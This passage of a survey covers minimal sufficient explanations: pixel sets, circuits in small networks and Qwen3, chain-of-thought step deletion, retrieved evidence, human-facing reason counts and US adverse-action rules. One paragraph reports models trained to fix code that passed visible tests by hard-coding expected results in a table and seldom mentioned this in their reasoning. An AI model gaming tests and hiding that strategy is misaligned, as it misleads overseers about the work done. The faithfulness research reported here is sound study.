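The set a search finds can depend on details unrelated to the model. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, ran the method on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. For one network, the chosen pixels clustered along the bottom edge of the images. The researchers traced this to the rule for breaking ties between equally unimportant pixels. When they broke ties at random, the chosen pixels moved towards the centre. A faster search that uses gradients found sets concentrated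 near the edges. All these sets were sufficient, so the bottom edge was one of several places where a search could find a sufficient set.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

The same problem arises when the units are parts of the network instead of parts of the input. A circuit is a subnetwork that reproduces some behaviour of the full network. Researchers look for circuits to work out what algorithm the network has learned.

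In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network is small enough that they could test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly. This count is not limited to minimal circuits. They also found an average of 536 ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates.

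As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These counts are too low because the search skipped circuits that kept most of the network. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

Choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation either. Méloux and colleagues question why anyone should reject a completely different explanation because it has one more neuron. They acknowledge the practical view that several incompatible explanations may be acceptable if each helps people predict or control the network.

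*Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tries to find every subset-minimal set, and calls these sets witnesses. Its example is a server that fails if its power supply fails, if both disks fail, or if one disk and the CPU fail. An engineer who wants to prevent another failure needs to know all the minimal causes, and knowing only the smallest, the power supply, would not be enough.

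Tsui and colleagues train a program to propose sets, and a checker labels each one "sufficient" or "not sufficient". Rewarding every sufficient set does not discourage unnecessary members, while adding a penalty for size leads the program to propose the smallest set repeatedly. They instead score the proposals in batches. If adding members never makes a sufficient set insufficient, every larger set that contains an accepted set is also sufficient. An accepted proposal's credit is the share of sets that contain it but no other accepted proposal in the batch. They measure this share as the probability of drawing such a set at random when each unit is included with probability 0.7.

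Suppose a batch for the server contains three proposals:

- The power supply alone earns 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, for the sets that include it but not disk 1.
- The power supply with disk 1 earns nothing, because the power supply alone already vouches for the same sets.
- The two disks together earn 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.147, for the sets that include both disks but not the power supply.

The rule therefore rewards both removing unnecessary members and finding new alternatives. Tsui and colleagues tested it on logical formulas with 14 variables and an average of 18 minimal sets each. Their method found 67% of the sets, while the best other learning method found 24%. One method with a size penalty proposed only minimal sets but found 7% of them, about one per formula.

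They then looked for circuits in Qwen3-1.7B, a language model that they divided into 476 parts. To test a circuit, they gave every part outside it the activity it had shown on a different question. A circuit passed if this shifted the model's predictions by no more than a fifth as much as replacing every part did. The search covered ten subjects from a multiple-choice exam and found about nine circuits per subject from which no single part could be removed. They show the full results for three subjects:

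| Circuits found | Median parts per circuit | Parts used in at least one circuit | Parts used in every circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 55 | 189 | 7 |
| 10 | 67 | 230 | 15 |
| 8 | 49 | 136 | 10 |

Someone who found just one of the 14 circuits in the first row would have a list of about 55 parts but could not tell that only seven of them appear in all 14.

The search counted a circuit as sufficient if it preserved at least 80% of the model's behaviour, by this measure, on 12 questions per subject. On new questions from the same subjects, these circuits preserved only 38%. Some of the variety among them may therefore arise because many different circuits can meet the threshold on so few questions.

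The assumption that a working circuit still works when parts are added also failed. When Tsui and colleagues added random parts to working circuits in this model, 83% of the enlarged circuits no longer passed. The method can still run, but finding an acceptable circuit no longer guarantees that larger circuits containing it will pass. A circuit from which no single part can be removed may also still contain a smaller working circuit.

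### Small sets that look meaningless

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used a method called input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the word least important to the model's prediction as long as the answer stays the same. They applied it to the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", which was about a paragraph on Nikola Tesla. The model gave the same correct answer when only the word "did" was left, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

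On average, the procedure left 2.3 words of a question about a paragraph, 2.3 words of a question about a picture, and 1.5 words of the second sentence in a pair whose relationship the model had to judge. It did not shorten the paragraph, picture or first sentence, so these counts measure only how much of the question or second sentence the model needed. People given the shortened questions about paragraphs scored 32 out of 100, compared with 81 for the originals. People asked to choose between the words the procedure left and words left by random deletion showed little preference.

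Carter and colleagues found something similar in the CIFAR-10 photographs, where three types of image classifier needed on average 2.2% to 2.5% of the pixels to reach 99% confidence. With the best 5% of the pixels and the rest blank, the networks were almost as accurate as with the whole image, and slightly more confident. Four people shown the same kind of pixel sets classified 19% of the images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Their accuracy rose to 40% with 30% of the pixels and 68% with half of them.

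In ImageNet's larger photographs, the sufficient pixels often lay outside the object. In a picture of a pizza, they traced the plate and the table, and in a picture of a traffic light, they were in the sky.

These results come from older models, mostly recurrent and convolutional networks. Carter and colleagues also tried a vision transformer, a more recent design, and got a similar-looking result, but they illustrate it with an example and do not report average set sizes. The numbers should not be applied to current models.

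### Poor evidence or unfamiliar inputs?

If the smallest sufficient set looks meaningless, the model may be relying on poor evidence, or it may only be responding strangely to fragments that were not in its training data. The second problem also affects the sufficiency score.

The clearest evidence of poor reasoning is an example from Feng and colleagues. A paragraph explains where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised before the Super Bowl, and the question asks about the Broncos. The procedure deleted "Broncos" first, and the model's confidence barely changed, although no one could answer the question without that word. The rest of the question was still there, so the unfamiliarity of a one-word fragment can't explain this. The model's prediction seems to have depended little on which team the question was about.

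The results on sentence pairs also suggest a real shortcut, because a second model with a different architecture gave the same answer to the shortened sentences 81% of the time. Feng and colleagues mention earlier work showing that the second sentences in this dataset contain accidental clues to the answer, which both models could have learned.

However, Feng and colleagues also showed that the number of words left can change a lot when ordinary performance does not. They trained their models further to be uncertain about shortened inputs:

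| Task | Accuracy on full inputs, before / after | Words left by reduction, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 77.4 / 78.0 | 2.3 / 5.0 |
| Sentence pairs | 85.7 / 85.7 | 1.5 / 2.2 |
| Questions about a picture | 61.6 / 61.5 | 2.3 / 2.9 |

After the extra training, the question about Tesla shrank to "spend Astor money on?" instead of "did". The training may also have changed how the models read full questions, but their accuracy doesn't suggest that it did. The simpler explanation is that the original counts were low partly because the models had not been trained to be unsure about fragments.

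For images, Carter and colleagues argue that the small sets contain real information. They trained new networks on only the chosen 5% of each image's pixels and tested them on new images reduced in the same way. These networks were nearly as accurate as networks trained on whole images, even when a different type of network had chosen the pixels.

| Network that chose the pixels | Its accuracy on whole images | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
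|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

The pattern in these figures weakens the argument, because accuracy depends mainly on which network selected the pixels and hardly at all on which network learned from them. ResNet20 was right 92.5% of the time with whole images, but 94.9% of the time with the 5% of each image selected by the more accurate ResNet18. Part of an image can't contain more information than the whole, so the improvement must come from the selection. ResNet18 had access to the full image, and its selection of pixels could reveal its prediction, much as the position of a single pixel revealed the digit in Jethani and colleagues' experiment.

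Some of the information is probably real, since networks trained on a random 5% of the pixels reached 50% to 54% accuracy. But other networks trained on whole images classified ResNet18's chosen pixels correctly only 26% to 29% of the time. If those pixels contained something that classifiers generally learn from photographs, the other networks should have done better.

Both explanations therefore have some support, and we cannot choose between them from the size of the set alone. A better test is to keep the input whole and change something that the small set leaves out, such as replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" in the question. The new question is just as natural but has a different answer, so a model that still gives the old answer is not using the team name.

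### When counts from two models are comparable

Two counts are comparable only if they use the same units, the same treatment of everything left out and the same definition of "enough". Even then, they may not be comparable if "enough" means reaching a certain confidence. Carter and colleagues drew no conclusions about differences between their networks because the networks were uncalibrated, meaning their confidence did not match how often they were right. An overconfident network reaches 99% confidence with fewer pixels, regardless of what it has learned.

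Correcting the confidence levels raised the average size of the sets from 2.4% to 2.9% of the image for ResNet20, from 2.5% to 3.5% for ResNet18 and from 2.2% to 8.3% for VGG16. VGG16 went from having the smallest sets to having the largest. But after the correction it reached 99% confidence on only 23 images, compared with 9,048 before, so the averages cover very different images. A comparison should use inputs on which both models meet the threshold. Another option is to require only that the predicted class stay the same. This correction never changes which class scores highest, so it would not affect set sizes measured that way.

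The models also need similar training on incomplete inputs if the test deletes or masks parts of the input. Feng and colleagues' models had the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy before and after the extra training, but on questions about a paragraph, one needed more than twice as many words as the other.

Differences can also come from the search. A method that doesn't guarantee the smallest set gives only an upper limit on its size, which may be much closer to the true minimum for one model than for the other. These problems are easiest to avoid with guaranteed reasons in models simple enough to find the smallest set exactly. For two linear classifiers with the same on/off features, for instance, the budget rule gives exact counts over the same possible inputs without using the models' confidence.

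Comparisons within one model are safer, because the training and the confidence scale are the same. In all three types of network, Carter and colleagues found that correctly classified images had larger sufficient sets than misclassified ones at every confidence threshold. Overconfidence doesn't explain this, since the networks were less confident about the misclassified images, which should have made the sufficient sets for those images larger.

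The contents of the sets can reveal differences that a count does not show. Carter and colleagues compared two networks that performed similarly on the beer reviews. Some of the first network's sets consisted of general praise, such as "delicious" or "very nice", while the second more often relied on combinations such as "complex" with "aroma". Sets that were sufficient for one network were usually not sufficient for the other.

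A model that needs a smaller sufficient set is not necessarily better. When Carter and colleagues averaged the outputs of several image classifiers, the combined classifier was more accurate but needed more pixels. They suggest that it needs several independent signals at once, while each member needs only its own. Finding a smaller sufficient set does make one explanation method better than another when both explain the same prediction of the same model under the same test. But when two models are compared, the one that needs fewer pixels may just require less evidence.

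## How many reasoning steps a language model's answer needs

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice called chain-of-thought reasoning. If we treat each step as a unit, we can ask how few the answer needs.

Chowdhury and Manocha call the smallest sufficient subset of reasoning steps the minimal core. Their answer-preserving test requires the core to produce the same answer as the full trace, and their distribution-preserving test also requires similar probabilities for all the candidate answers. Both tests compare the model's output only with its own output on the full trace, so a core can be sufficient for a wrong answer. The compression ratio is the number of steps in the core divided by the number in the full trace. If four steps of a ten-step trace form the core, the ratio is 0.4 and the other six steps can be removed.

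### Deleting steps until the answer changes

A trace of ten steps has 1,024 subsets, too many to test for every question. Chowdhury and Manocha instead use greedy backward deletion, described earlier, which removes the least harmful step in each round until any further removal would change the answer. Each round tests the removal of every remaining step, one at a time, so a ten-step trace takes at most 55 checks.

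One of their examples asks for the sum of the squares of two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. The trace has six steps, and the core keeps three: the identity (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b², the substitution 100 = a² + b² + 42, and the conclusion that a² + b² = 58. The procedure drops an opening remark and a check that solves for the numbers, 3 and 7, and adds their squares.

The three remaining steps are probably not the smallest core, even though they make a neat derivation. The last step states the answer, so a model given only that step would very likely still answer 58.

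Greedy deletion can also miss a smaller core when two steps have to go together. Suppose the question is what three $10 tickets cost, and the trace misreads the price and then corrects it:

1. "A ticket costs $12."
2. "That is $2 too high, so take $2 off the ticket price."

A model that follows both steps answers $30. Without the correction it answers $36, and without the misreading it may take $2 off the true price and answer $24. Deleting steps one at a time therefore leaves both in place, although the model could answer $30 with neither. Here, adding a step can make a sufficient set of steps insufficient, as adding parts did in the circuits that Tsui and colleagues found.

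### Nearly half the steps were removable

Chowdhury and Manocha applied the procedure to six benchmarks and four models: GPT-5, Qwen3-32B, and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. On average, traces shrank from 9.9 steps to 5.3. They report that 46% of steps were removable and that the model kept its original answer in 86% of cases. The table shows the smallest model and GPT-5. The other two fell between them in core length and in how often they kept their original answer.

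| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B: steps before → after (answer kept) | GPT-5: steps before → after (answer kept) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 8.9 → 4.4 (90%) | 9.8 → 3.8 (96%) |
| StrategyQA (everyday knowledge) | 7.4 → 3.7 (88%) | 8.1 → 3.2 (95%) |
| MATH500 (advanced mathematics) | 12.3 → 7.3 (84%) | 13.7 → 6.5 (90%) |
| AMC23 (competition mathematics) | 9.8 → 6.0 (81%) | 10.9 → 5.2 (90%) |
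| AIME24 (harder competition mathematics) | 10.2 → 6.7 (77%) | 11.4 → 6.0 (85%) |
| GPQA-Diamond (expert science) | 7.8 → 5.0 (76%) | 8.7 → 4.4 (84%) |

A procedure that deletes a step only when the answer stays the same should preserve the answer every time, but it did so only 86% of the time. The paper does not explain the gap, which could be due to random variation between runs. Because the other 14% of these "cores" were not sufficient when tested, the average size of a sufficient core may be larger than 5.3 steps.

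The choice of steps matters. In a separate comparison on four of the benchmarks, removing half the steps at random kept the answer in 47% of cases, and greedy deletion kept it in 79%. Other models gave the same answer 85% of the time when given the core, 88% with the full trace and 64% with a random subset as long as the core. But if a core contains a step that states the answer, another model can copy the answer from that step.

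The count also depends on how a step is defined. The average core has about 3.4 units when the traces are divided into paragraphs, 5.2 when they are divided into numbered steps, and 6.3 when they are divided into sentences. Stricter tests also raise the count. Cores kept 54% of the steps when only the answer had to stay the same, 61% when the distribution had to stay within a tolerance of 0.10, and 66% when the tolerance was 0.05.

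### Why repeated steps score low on necessity

To measure how much a single step matters, Chowdhury and Manocha remove it from the full trace and record how much the model's loss increases:

Δₜ = loss without step t − loss with all steps

The loss is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to its original answer. Negative scores are set to zero, and each score is then divided by the total. On average, the three highest-scoring steps account for 65% of the measured necessity, compared with about 30% if all the steps in a trace of average length mattered equally.

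Repeated steps distort these shares. Suppose two steps state the same crucial fact and a third adds a minor detail. The answer has a probability of 0.9 with the full trace, 0.9 with one copy of the fact removed, 0.3 with both copies removed, and 0.8 with only the detail removed. Each copy scores 0 and the detail scores 0.12, so the detail gets 100% of the measured necessity, although the fact matters far more. Chowdhury and Manocha acknowledge this, and describe the score as a step's unique contribution rather than its total effect. The 65% may therefore partly reflect repetition among the other steps.

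### Answering with no steps at all

The main objection to these counts is that the model may not have needed any of the steps. Another of Chowdhury and Manocha's examples asks whether a person would need a passport to fly from New York to Paris. The core has three of the six steps, but most language models could answer "yes" immediately. If the model can do so, the smallest core is empty, just as the spam classifier needed no supporting arguments for an ordinary message.

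Chowdhury and Manocha describe sufficiency as a fact about how the model behaves when it is given the kept steps. They do not claim that their cores show how the model reached its answer. They define cores in a way that allows an empty one, but report no results for traces with every step removed.

The random deletions offer indirect evidence that the reasoning text affects the answer. On StrategyQA, where the answer is yes or no, the model kept its answer only 55% of the time when half the steps were removed at random. A model that ignored its steps would have kept its answer much more often. But a trace with missing steps can be worse than no trace, as the ticket example shows, so this result cannot replace a test that removes every step.

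Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran such a test on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using questions with two possible answers. They also tried to predict the model's final answer from its internal activity just before it wrote the first step. The last column below measures how well this worked, from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect. These are the results for the largest model, Gemma 2 9B:

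| Task | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Predictability of the answer before any step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging whether sports statements are plausible | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The steps made almost no difference on the first two tasks but clearly helped with logical deduction, where the answer was also hardest to predict in advance. A core for an anachronism question is therefore much less likely than a core for a logic question to describe how the model reached its answer.

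The result also depends on how researchers remove the reasoning. Cox and colleagues replaced the written steps with three dots in examples the model had answered correctly. This changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its answers about sports, far more than one would expect from its 77.8% accuracy when asked only for an answer.

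Reasoning steps may affect a model's answer even when the model can answer without them. On the anachronism questions, reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer changed more than half of every model's answers. So an empty core shows that the steps were unnecessary, but the model may still have used them when they were present.

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) studied newer and larger models. They removed one sentence of the reasoning at a time, tested each sentence alone, and compared accuracy with and without reasoning. For a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, removing one sentence changed the answer to a school arithmetic problem 91% of the time, and a single sentence recovered it only 6% of the time. For GPT-5.4 classifying film reviews, removing one sentence changed the answer 0.1% of the time, and a single sentence recovered it 98%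 of the time.

They also describe a case in between, where reasoning helps but no particular sentence matters. On arithmetic, Kimi-K2.5 was right 96% of the time with reasoning and 2% without, yet removing one sentence changed only 1.4% of its answers.

Some of these figures are doubtful. Without reasoning, Kimi-K2.5 scored 3% on film reviews, and 0% when the researchers tried different wordings. Guessing between "positive" and "negative" would score about 50%, so the model was probably not giving answers the test could count. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's o4-mini, which Basu and Chakraborty rate as the most faithful model in the study. A single sentence recovered its verdict on a review only 1.6% of the time, also far below guessing.

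They also argue that redundancy cannot explain GPT-5.4's low necessity. They reason that if a trace contains k separate routes to the answer, at most 1/k of the deletions should matter, so a necessity of 0.1% would imply at least 1,000 routes. But their inequality gives a maximum of 1,000 routes, not a minimum. Two complete routes are enough to reduce necessity to zero, because one remains intact whichever step is removed.

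A no-reasoning control would separate questions that need no steps from questions where the core makes a difference. Reporting the share of empty cores and the average size of the others would be more informative than a single average. If half the questions need no steps and the other half need six, an average of three describes neither group. For models that also reason in hidden text, the control would have to limit that reasoning too, or the model could work out the missing steps there.

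### Replacing a step and continuing from there

Deletion leaves the later steps in place, including any that repeat the result of the deleted one. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, instead replace a step with a different one and have a model write the rest of the reasoning again. If a correct trace has its step t replaced in k separate attempts, then

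necessity of step t ≈ 1 − (share of the k new traces that pass a check)

The check tests whether the new reasoning is coherent and reaches the correct answer. A step scores low if the model can easily solve the problem another way, even if the original answer depended on that step. Sufficiency also means something different here, because a trace is sufficient if it leads to the correct answer rather than to the model's original answer.

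Removing low-scoring steps shortened Qwen-2.5-72B's average trace from 8.1 steps to 2.0 on school arithmetic, from 9.2 to 5.1 on MATH-500, and only from 12.5 to 12.3 on AIME. Accuracy rose on all three, but the procedure uses the correct answers to decide which steps to keep, so this does not show that shorter reasoning works better on new questions.

A fairer test is to train a model on the shortened traces. Before this training, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote 77 steps on MATH-500 and got 76.4% right. After training on shortened traces, it wrote 33 steps and got 78.2% right, while after training on the same traces at full length, it wrote 55 steps and got 81.6% right. The steps that Yu and colleagues' method removed were therefore sometimes useful for learning. On everyday knowledge questions, however, the model trained on shortened traces used fewer steps and was more accurate.

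### Whether the reasoning tells another model the answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, treat sufficiency as a matter of degree and measure it for the whole trace. They give the reasoning to a second model and calculate the entropy of its answer, which is 0 bits if it is certain and 1 bit if it considers two answers equally likely. Lower entropy means more sufficient reasoning. They add two other requirements:

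- **Completeness:** once the reasoning is known, the original prompt provides almost no further information about the answer.
- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning changes the answer.

A count of steps can miss a failure of completeness. In one experiment, models trained to repair faulty code learned to pass the visible tests by storing the expected results in a table. A model trained in the standard way discussed ordinary bugs in its reasoning and hardly ever mentioned the table, so any core drawn from that reasoning would leave out the strategy behind the answer. When only the reasoning part of each response directly shaped the training updates, the model mentioned the table much more often in its reasoning, although it still cheated.

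Jia and colleagues checked their measures on difficult science questions where adding a hint had changed the model's answer. Four other language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. The reasoning did so in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Entropy correctly ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, as did measures of how sensitive the answer was to small changes in the prompt and the reasoning. A necessity measure based on hiding the reasoning and comparing the answer distributions ranked the two models in the wrong order.

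This validation is limited, because a measure that ranked two models at random would be right half the time. The distribution-based measure of completeness also became unreliable when a model was almost certain of its answer, which is common after training. Entropy can be low even when the second model is certain of a different answer from the one the first model gave, so a sufficiency test should also check that the two answers agree.

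### Counting retrieved passages

Language models also answer questions using documents that a search system finds, so the units of an explanation can be passages instead of reasoning steps. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026) gives an example where the answer is that a delivery took five days. Two dates together are sufficient to work this out, while a record with only one of them is relevant but not sufficient.

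*Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification* (2024) looks for sets of passages that together fully support a claim and include no unnecessary passages. In its example, one passage fully supports the claim when combined with either of two others, so the claim has two minimal groups of two passages each.

In *MiniVer-V* (2026), annotators marked the minimal evidence for 195 claims about short videos. On average, they chose 3.7 of 28.3 available items. True claims needed an average of 3.3 items and false ones 3.7. Claims that the evidence could not settle needed 4.6, because the annotators had to show that no small set was enough. Fifteen of the sets had ten items and only two had nine, which suggests a limit of ten items per set. If there was such a limit, the true averages would be somewhat higher.

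These counts measure what supports a claim, which can differ from what a model needs to answer. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) defines sufficient support precisely. It breaks a question into required facts and counts a set of passages as sufficient if those facts follow logically from what the passages state. Adding a passage to a sufficient set can never make it insufficient.

*CoverSynth* (2026) instead tests whether a model answers correctly after reading the passages. On one dataset written by people, the supposedly complete evidence was enough for a correct answer only 61% of the time. A model can also need less evidence than the logic requires. For example, the passage that names a film's director may be essential for finding the passage that gives the director's birthplace, but a model that already has the second passage may not need the first.

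The no-steps objection also applies to retrieval, because models can answer from memory. *SELD* (Lei and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a travel guide that says to drive on the right. Without that sentence, one model may still answer "the right" by default, while another switches to "the left". In 63% to 78% of pairs in their data, the answer stayed the same both when a key sentence was deleted and when an equally long unimportant one was deleted instead. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, about one in five correct answers stayed correct even when the passages no longer contained enough information to answer.

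To address this, Lei and Liu compare the scores the model gives to every possible next word, including words it would almost never choose. Among pairs where the answer had not changed, this comparison identified the deletion of the key sentence 83% of the time, against 50% by chance. A standard measure of the distance between the two distributions did so 70% of the time, because it depends mostly on the few likeliest words. A distribution-preserving test can therefore detect lost evidence that an answer-preserving test misses, but its accuracy depends on how distance is measured.

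A model can answer correctly from too little evidence even if it hasn't memorized the answer. In *Learning What Matters*, Allchin (2026) trained small models to follow a chain of three records, where the first points to the second, the second points to the third, and the third contains the answer. When the rest of the chain was hidden, the models often copied the only value still visible, which was the correct answer, so fewer than three records counted as sufficient. Allchin then built a harder version with the records in random positions and two decoy chains, so that only following the real chain to its end would give the answer.

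## How many reasons to give a person

How many reasons people need depends on what they already know and what they want to do, such as predict the next decision, find an error or get a different result. That number can differ from the number of arguments sufficient to determine the model's output. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni did not compare the two numbers in their experiments with readers, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of explanation.

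### When premises are enough

Informal logic, the study of arguments in ordinary language, has its own concept of sufficiency. Stab and Gurevych (2017), in *Recognizing Insufficiently Supported Arguments in Argumentative Essays*, take it from the logicians Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair, who set three criteria for a good argument. Every premise should be relevant to the claim and acceptable as fact or common knowledge, and the premises together should be sufficient, meaning that they give enough evidence to accept the claim.

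This is a standard for what people should believe, whereas a sufficient set describes what a model does. The word "did" was sufficient for a model's answer about Tesla, but it gives a reader no reason to accept that answer.

The number of premises needed depends on the claim. In one of Stab and Gurevych's examples, the only support for the claim that tourism harms natural habitats is the damage to the Great Barrier Reef. One case is not enough for such a general claim, though it would be enough for the claim that tourism *can* harm habitats.

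Stab and Gurevych had people judge 1,029 arguments from student essays, and they found about a third insufficient. Three people independently judged a subset of 433 and agreed 91% of the time, or 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many disagreements involved claims with words such as "can". Others involved arguments with many premises, which one annotator was much more willing to accept. Stab and Gurevych infer that people are more likely to see a longer argument as sufficient, so a long list of reasons may look adequate even when it is not.

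Their best program identified insufficient arguments with 84% accuracy. Gurcke, Alshomary and Wachsmuth (2021), in *Assessing the Sufficiency of Arguments through Conclusion Generation*, tried to improve on this by using a language model to write a conclusion from the premises. They expected the generated conclusion to resemble the original only if the premises were sufficient. Their best classifier reached an F1 score of 0.885, about the same as human annotators, but a version given no conclusion scored 0.875. That version could not check whether the premises supported the conclusion, so it had probably learned what good premises usually look like. Gurcke and colleagues acknowledge that the data barely test sufficiency as it is defined.

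In 29 of 50 insufficient arguments checked by hand, the language model had written a different conclusion that the premises did support, often a more specific one. An explanation with too few reasons can likewise become accurate if it claims less, for example by calling them "some of the reasons".

### What longer explanations cost the reader

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen et al., 2019) measured how the length of an explanation affects the people using it. Participants read rules about the food preferences or medical needs of fictional aliens, so they couldn't rely on prior knowledge. They used the rules to choose a recommendation, check one, or work out whether a change in circumstances would affect it.

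The rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines. Of the 300 people recruited for these two experiments, 128 passed the practice questions and stayed in the analysis. Among correct answers, each extra line added about 1.0 seconds in the food version and 1.2 in the medical version, so ten lines took 8 or 9 seconds longer than two. The effect on accuracy was not significant, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy before speed. (The paper's text names the food version as the one with a significant effect on time, but its p-values point to the medical version.)

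Most of the extra lines covered other situations, so this effect comes mainly from searching for the right rule. A separate experiment is closer to adding reasons, because it introduced one, three or five new concepts and participants had to use all of them to find the answer. Each new concept added about 6 seconds, while repeating a condition in several rules had no significant effect, which suggests that an additional idea slows a reader more than an additional line does.

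Two more recent studies tested shorter explanations directly. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) explains plans that several software agents make together, such as meeting schedules. In its example, the chosen option costs 2 and the alternative costs 5 (3 plus 2). The cost of 3 alone justifies the choice, so the explanation can leave out the other cost. The method adds the alternative's costs from largest to smallest until the total reaches the cost of the chosen option, much as one finds a support count. People in the user study preferred shorter explanations, but preference may differ from understanding.

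Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, measured understanding by asking people to classify new cases. Participants saw two examples each of flowers, mushrooms and cacti, with explanations, and then classified six new specimens of each kind without help. Some explanations were complete, while others left out irrelevant details, grouped similar ones, or did both. Leaving details out made people faster, and grouping them made people more accurate.

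One of their illustrations suggests why the two changes might work differently. A flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, a head larger than its leaves, and a habitat of water or mud. If every flower being considered has spiky leaves, an explanation can omit them. For a flower growing in water, it is then sufficient to give the habitat as "water", but "water or mud" also prepares the reader for a flower growing in mud. The smallest sufficient explanation of one case can therefore be too narrow for someone who has to judge the next. Omitting the leaves is also risky, because a reader who later sees a smooth-leaved flower will not know that it fails the rule.

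Layout also matters. In *Less or More* (2025), a study of explanations for very small screens, participants reported less mental effort with structured explanations than with unstructured ones.

### When extra reasons weaken the others

An argument with a weight of zero has no effect on a linear model's prediction, but useless information can affect people's predictions. Peters and Rothbart's *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* describes a 1981 finding by Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley that details with no predictive value "watered down" information that did help predict a person's behaviour. Psychologists call this the dilution effect.

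*The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes the effect partly to the rules of everyday conversation. People normally assume that what they are told is relevant, so they give weight to details that deserve none. Based on two experiments, Peters and Rothbart suggest instead that the extra details make a person seem a better or worse fit for a category, and that typical details can eliminate or even reverse the effect.

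These studies support leaving out arguments that made no difference to the prediction. They support leaving out arguments that had a small effect less strongly, because the details added in the experiments were irrelevant.

A long list can also make people suspicious. In *When three charms but four alarms*, Shu and Carlson (2014) found that three positive claims give the best impression of a product or service when people know that the source wants to persuade them. Carlson says in CBIA's *In Marketing Three’s a Charm* that further claims make people sceptical and lead them to discount all the claims. The marketing site MarketingExperiments adds that this scepticism is less likely when people have to process many messages quickly.

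The result concerns favourable impressions, so three is not a general limit on how many reasons people can understand. A lender who wants applicants to accept a refusal has different interests from an applicant who wants to check it.

### Measuring size

Researchers who evaluate explanations often report their size without asking users anything. If an explanation scores the importance of each feature, researchers can count the features that score above a threshold. The DFKI catalogue lists alternatives: dividing that count by the total number of inputs, plotting it for many thresholds, or using a measure that needs no threshold, such as entropy, which is low when a few features have most of the importance.

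The four patterns in the sausage sentence have absolute contributions of 1.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. All four exceed a threshold of 0.3, two exceed 0.8 and one exceeds 1. Their entropy is 1.87 bits, the same as for about 3.7 equally important patterns. None of these measures shows whether the patterns are enough for the prediction.

For rule-based explanations, one can count the rules or the conditions in each rule, and report the average, total or maximum. One can also count the cases that each rule covers. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), explanations with one or two concepts tended to cover more images than those with three or more, partly because adding a condition cannot make an explanation fit more images.

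*Procedure without Judgment* (2026), which tests whether small language models can find minimal sufficient reasons, measures size against what the prediction needs:

surplus = size of the explanation − size of the smallest sufficient reason

A negative surplus means that the explanation is insufficient. A positive surplus does not always mean that the explanation is padded, though the paper interprets it that way. In the earlier example, where either A alone or B and C together were enough, B and C together have a surplus of 1 although neither is superfluous. B alone has a surplus of 0 but is insufficient. Surplus is therefore useful only alongside a direct test of sufficiency, which the paper also reports.

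### The reasons for refusing credit

US lenders must decide how many reasons to give when they refuse someone credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require them to disclose the specific reasons or tell applicants they can ask for them. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes two purposes of this requirement from the law's 1976 legislative history, which are to discourage discrimination and to show applicants where their credit status falls short.

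The regulator's official interpretation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires lenders to disclose the "principal reasons" but does not set a number. It adds that disclosing more than four is "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". This advice does not allow a lender to omit a fifth principal reason. When a scoring system makes the decision, the lender must disclose every factor that was a principal reason.

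The reasons can be brief. A lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant's was too short or why that matters. The interpretation also allows more than one way of choosing the reasons. A lender can select the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for people who only just passed or for all applicants.

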